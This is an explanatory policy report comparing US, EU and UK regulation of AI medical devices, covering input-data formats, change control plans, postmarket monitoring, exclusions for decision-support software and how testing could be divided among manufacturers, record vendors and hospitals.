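The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, requires most manufacturers to validate a device for its intended use. Since February 2026, its quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard. If the intended use depends on a connection to another medical device, the standard requires the manufacturer to test the two together. This requirement does not clearly cover a hospital's record software, which is often not a medical device.

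The FDA's draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices comes closer to requiring tests in the live format. It recommends that manufacturers describe the device's inputs and test it on data that represent its intended use, but this is not binding, and they can propose another approach. In January 2026, the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

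A manufacturer generally needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. It can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes and the tests each must pass. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Under FDA guidance, a plan may cover some changes to a device's inputs, so it could include a second export format.

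Manufacturers have most of the monitoring duties. They must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, but federal device law does not generally require them to measure how well an AI device performs. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, explains that the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect data on a device already on sale.

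### European Union

The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to validate their software and provide clinical evidence for its intended purpose. It also requires devices that work with other products to do so reliably and safely, which should cover a link to a record system. It does not require test data to be in the format the software receives in actual use.

Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must tell a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, about substantial changes they plan. EU guidance on devices certified under the older rules treats a new channel of interoperability as a significant change. That might include a new FHIR connection but not a new column in an existing export. Manufacturers must also monitor each device throughout its life and report serious incidents.

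The AI Act goes further on input data. It classifies medical AI as "high-risk" if a notified body must assess the device. Test data for a high-risk system must suit the setting where people will use it. A hospital that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. The hospital must also monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, unless the manufacturer planned the change and the original assessment covered it.

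These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as passed in 2024 applies them from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed that most of the high-risk duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices. This second change could remove the clearest European duty on hospitals to check the data they send.

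### United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under rules based on older EU directives, while Northern Ireland follows current EU device law. The British rules require evidence for a device's intended purpose but do not specify that this evidence must come from live-format data.

The MHRA has studied the problem through the AI Airlock, a programme that works with companies to test how the rules apply to their products. One product, TORTUS, writes clinical notes from recorded conversations. Its filter against attempts to manipulate the model greatly reduced unwanted content in virtual tests but had no significant effect in live use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the model. Another component, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. The MHRA concludes that manufacturers should design tests with live conditions in mind and plan their monitoring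 from the start.

The programme also found that the type of technical change does not determine whether the change is significant. Removing a clinician's confirmation step, for example, may make the device riskier without changing the model. A new input format could likewise be trivial for one device and significant for another.

A plan for managing changes to input formats could follow the one proposed for the NHS's Safe Summarisation tool, which summarises patients' hospital stays for discharge. That plan covers new prompts, reference data and underlying models, and would block a change if measures such as completeness fell below set limits.

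Draft UK rules would give plans of this kind legal force. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *MHRA Publishes Draft Amendment to the UK Medical Devices Regulations* gives expected dates of December 2026 for adoption and June 2027 for taking effect. The rules would not cover devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, which manufacturers usually certify themselves.

Manufacturers already have binding duties to monitor their devices. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent advisory body, recommended continuous monitoring and staged approval, in which new models would first operate under close supervision. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares staged approval to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations in October, according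 to *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), but this does not change the law. The third phase of the Airlock, which also opened in October, focuses on monitoring.

### Tools outside the device rules

US law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic devices.
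- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals.
- It lets them review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

Input format is part of the legal test. Software that reads the voltage trace of an ECG cannot qualify, but software that reads the coded diagnosis "atrial fibrillation" might, even if both recommend the same drug for the same patient.

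A medication tool for pharmacists could also qualify if it explained its advice. It would then not be subject to the FDA's requirements before or after launch, as *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), by the law firm Haynes Boone, notes. But the explanation would not reveal a fact the export had dropped, such as a penicillin allergy.

This exclusion does not cover software for patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that device policies still apply to patient software that meets the definition of a device. General chatbots usually stay outside the rules because device status depends largely on what the maker intends the product to do. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health isn't for diagnosis or treatment therefore matters legally, but it may not be decisive if the company's other claims or the product's design suggest a medical purpose. EU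 and UK law also rely on intended purpose.

The UK's rules also exclude some tools for clinicians. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the MHRA does not consider voice tools to be medical devices if they are only used to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. These tools could still harm a patient, for example if a summary leaves out an allergy.

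The main argument for including more of these tools is that a disclaimer does not control what a model writes. The Airlock found possible content outside TORTUS's intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without active safeguards and 20% with them. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, also ranked chatbot misuse first in its *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026*, based on expert judgement rather than a count of injuries.

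Opponents argue that more regulation would slow useful products and divert attention from riskier ones. For this reason, the American Hospital Association wants the FDA not to apply new monitoring standards to decision-support software that is excluded from device regulation, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Device approval also suits general chatbots poorly, because they answer questions on every subject and their makers may update them often.

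Regulation could cover some of a chatbot's functions and not others. In an Airlock workshop on a weight-loss product, participants were comfortable treating general diet advice as wellness support, but many saw a patient-specific explanation of test results as closer to a medical device. By that standard, ChatGPT's feature for reading a user's connected records is a stronger candidate for regulation than its answers to general health questions. This boundary would be hard to enforce, because a user can paste the same test results into an ordinary chat.

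### ECRI's plan to track AI devices

On 18 November 2026 ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in hospitals. The framework is meant to measure how the devices perform over time where clinicians use them, and ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build it. Schabacker gave no timetable, contract value or names of hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

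ECRI has also opened its network for reporting device problems to reports about AI. AuntMinnie's *ECRI expands reporting network to track AI errors in patient care* reports that nearly a third of the 124 safety and quality leaders ECRI surveyed had come across an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. Such errors are therefore familiar to many hospitals, but the survey does not measure how often they occur because it did not count correct outputs.

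Regular measurement could also find faults that nobody notices or reports. To show whether format caused a fault, the framework would have to log each hospital's record system, export version and model version. Otherwise, a device that failed only with one export might appear to perform slightly worse everywhere.

### Who should do the testing

People who want more evidence before approval often point to recalls. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls, and about 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement errors. Better testing might have caught some of these problems, but the 43% partly reflects how new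 the devices were, because a device authorised in 2024 could only have had an early recall by the end of the study.

Hospitals differ greatly in staff and money, so if approval depends on local testing, patients at a small rural hospital may get the least protection. Local testing also wastes effort, because every hospital has to look for the same fault in the same product.

Supporters of local testing reply that a manufacturer cannot test a format it has never seen. Only a silent trial revealed that the kidney ultrasound model failed on PNG images, and more evidence before approval would not have helped unless it had included PNGs. Early approval can also benefit patients if the tool is good and someone monitors it closely.

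Device makers have argued that existing quality rules require enough monitoring. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* cites their duties to handle complaints and correct faulty products. Those duties help with visible failures but do little about silent ones. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* suggests that the FDA could require manufacturers to do more, from periodic retesting to continuous monitoring, depending on the risk. Paragon Health Institute prefers targeted checks of devices whose consistency is in doubt. Such checks would cost less, but someone would first need evidence of a problem.

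Each party can test the part it controls. A manufacturer can test its model on named formats and publish the results, a health-record vendor can test each version of its export, and a hospital can check how its own staff fill in the fields. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each spent 75 hours verifying 300 records, for a total of 75,000 hours. If they used only 20 export versions between them, testing each version once with 300 records would take 1,500 hours. Each hospital could then verify 30 of its own records in 7.5 hours, bringing the total to 9,000 hours.

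This would work only if hospitals found out about changes in time. The National Commission recommends that contracts set out which risks the manufacturer and the healthcare provider will each control. For input format, a contract could require the manufacturer to notify the hospital before changing the model, and the hospital to notify the manufacturer before changing how it exports data. It should also name the person who can switch the tool off if either fails to do so.
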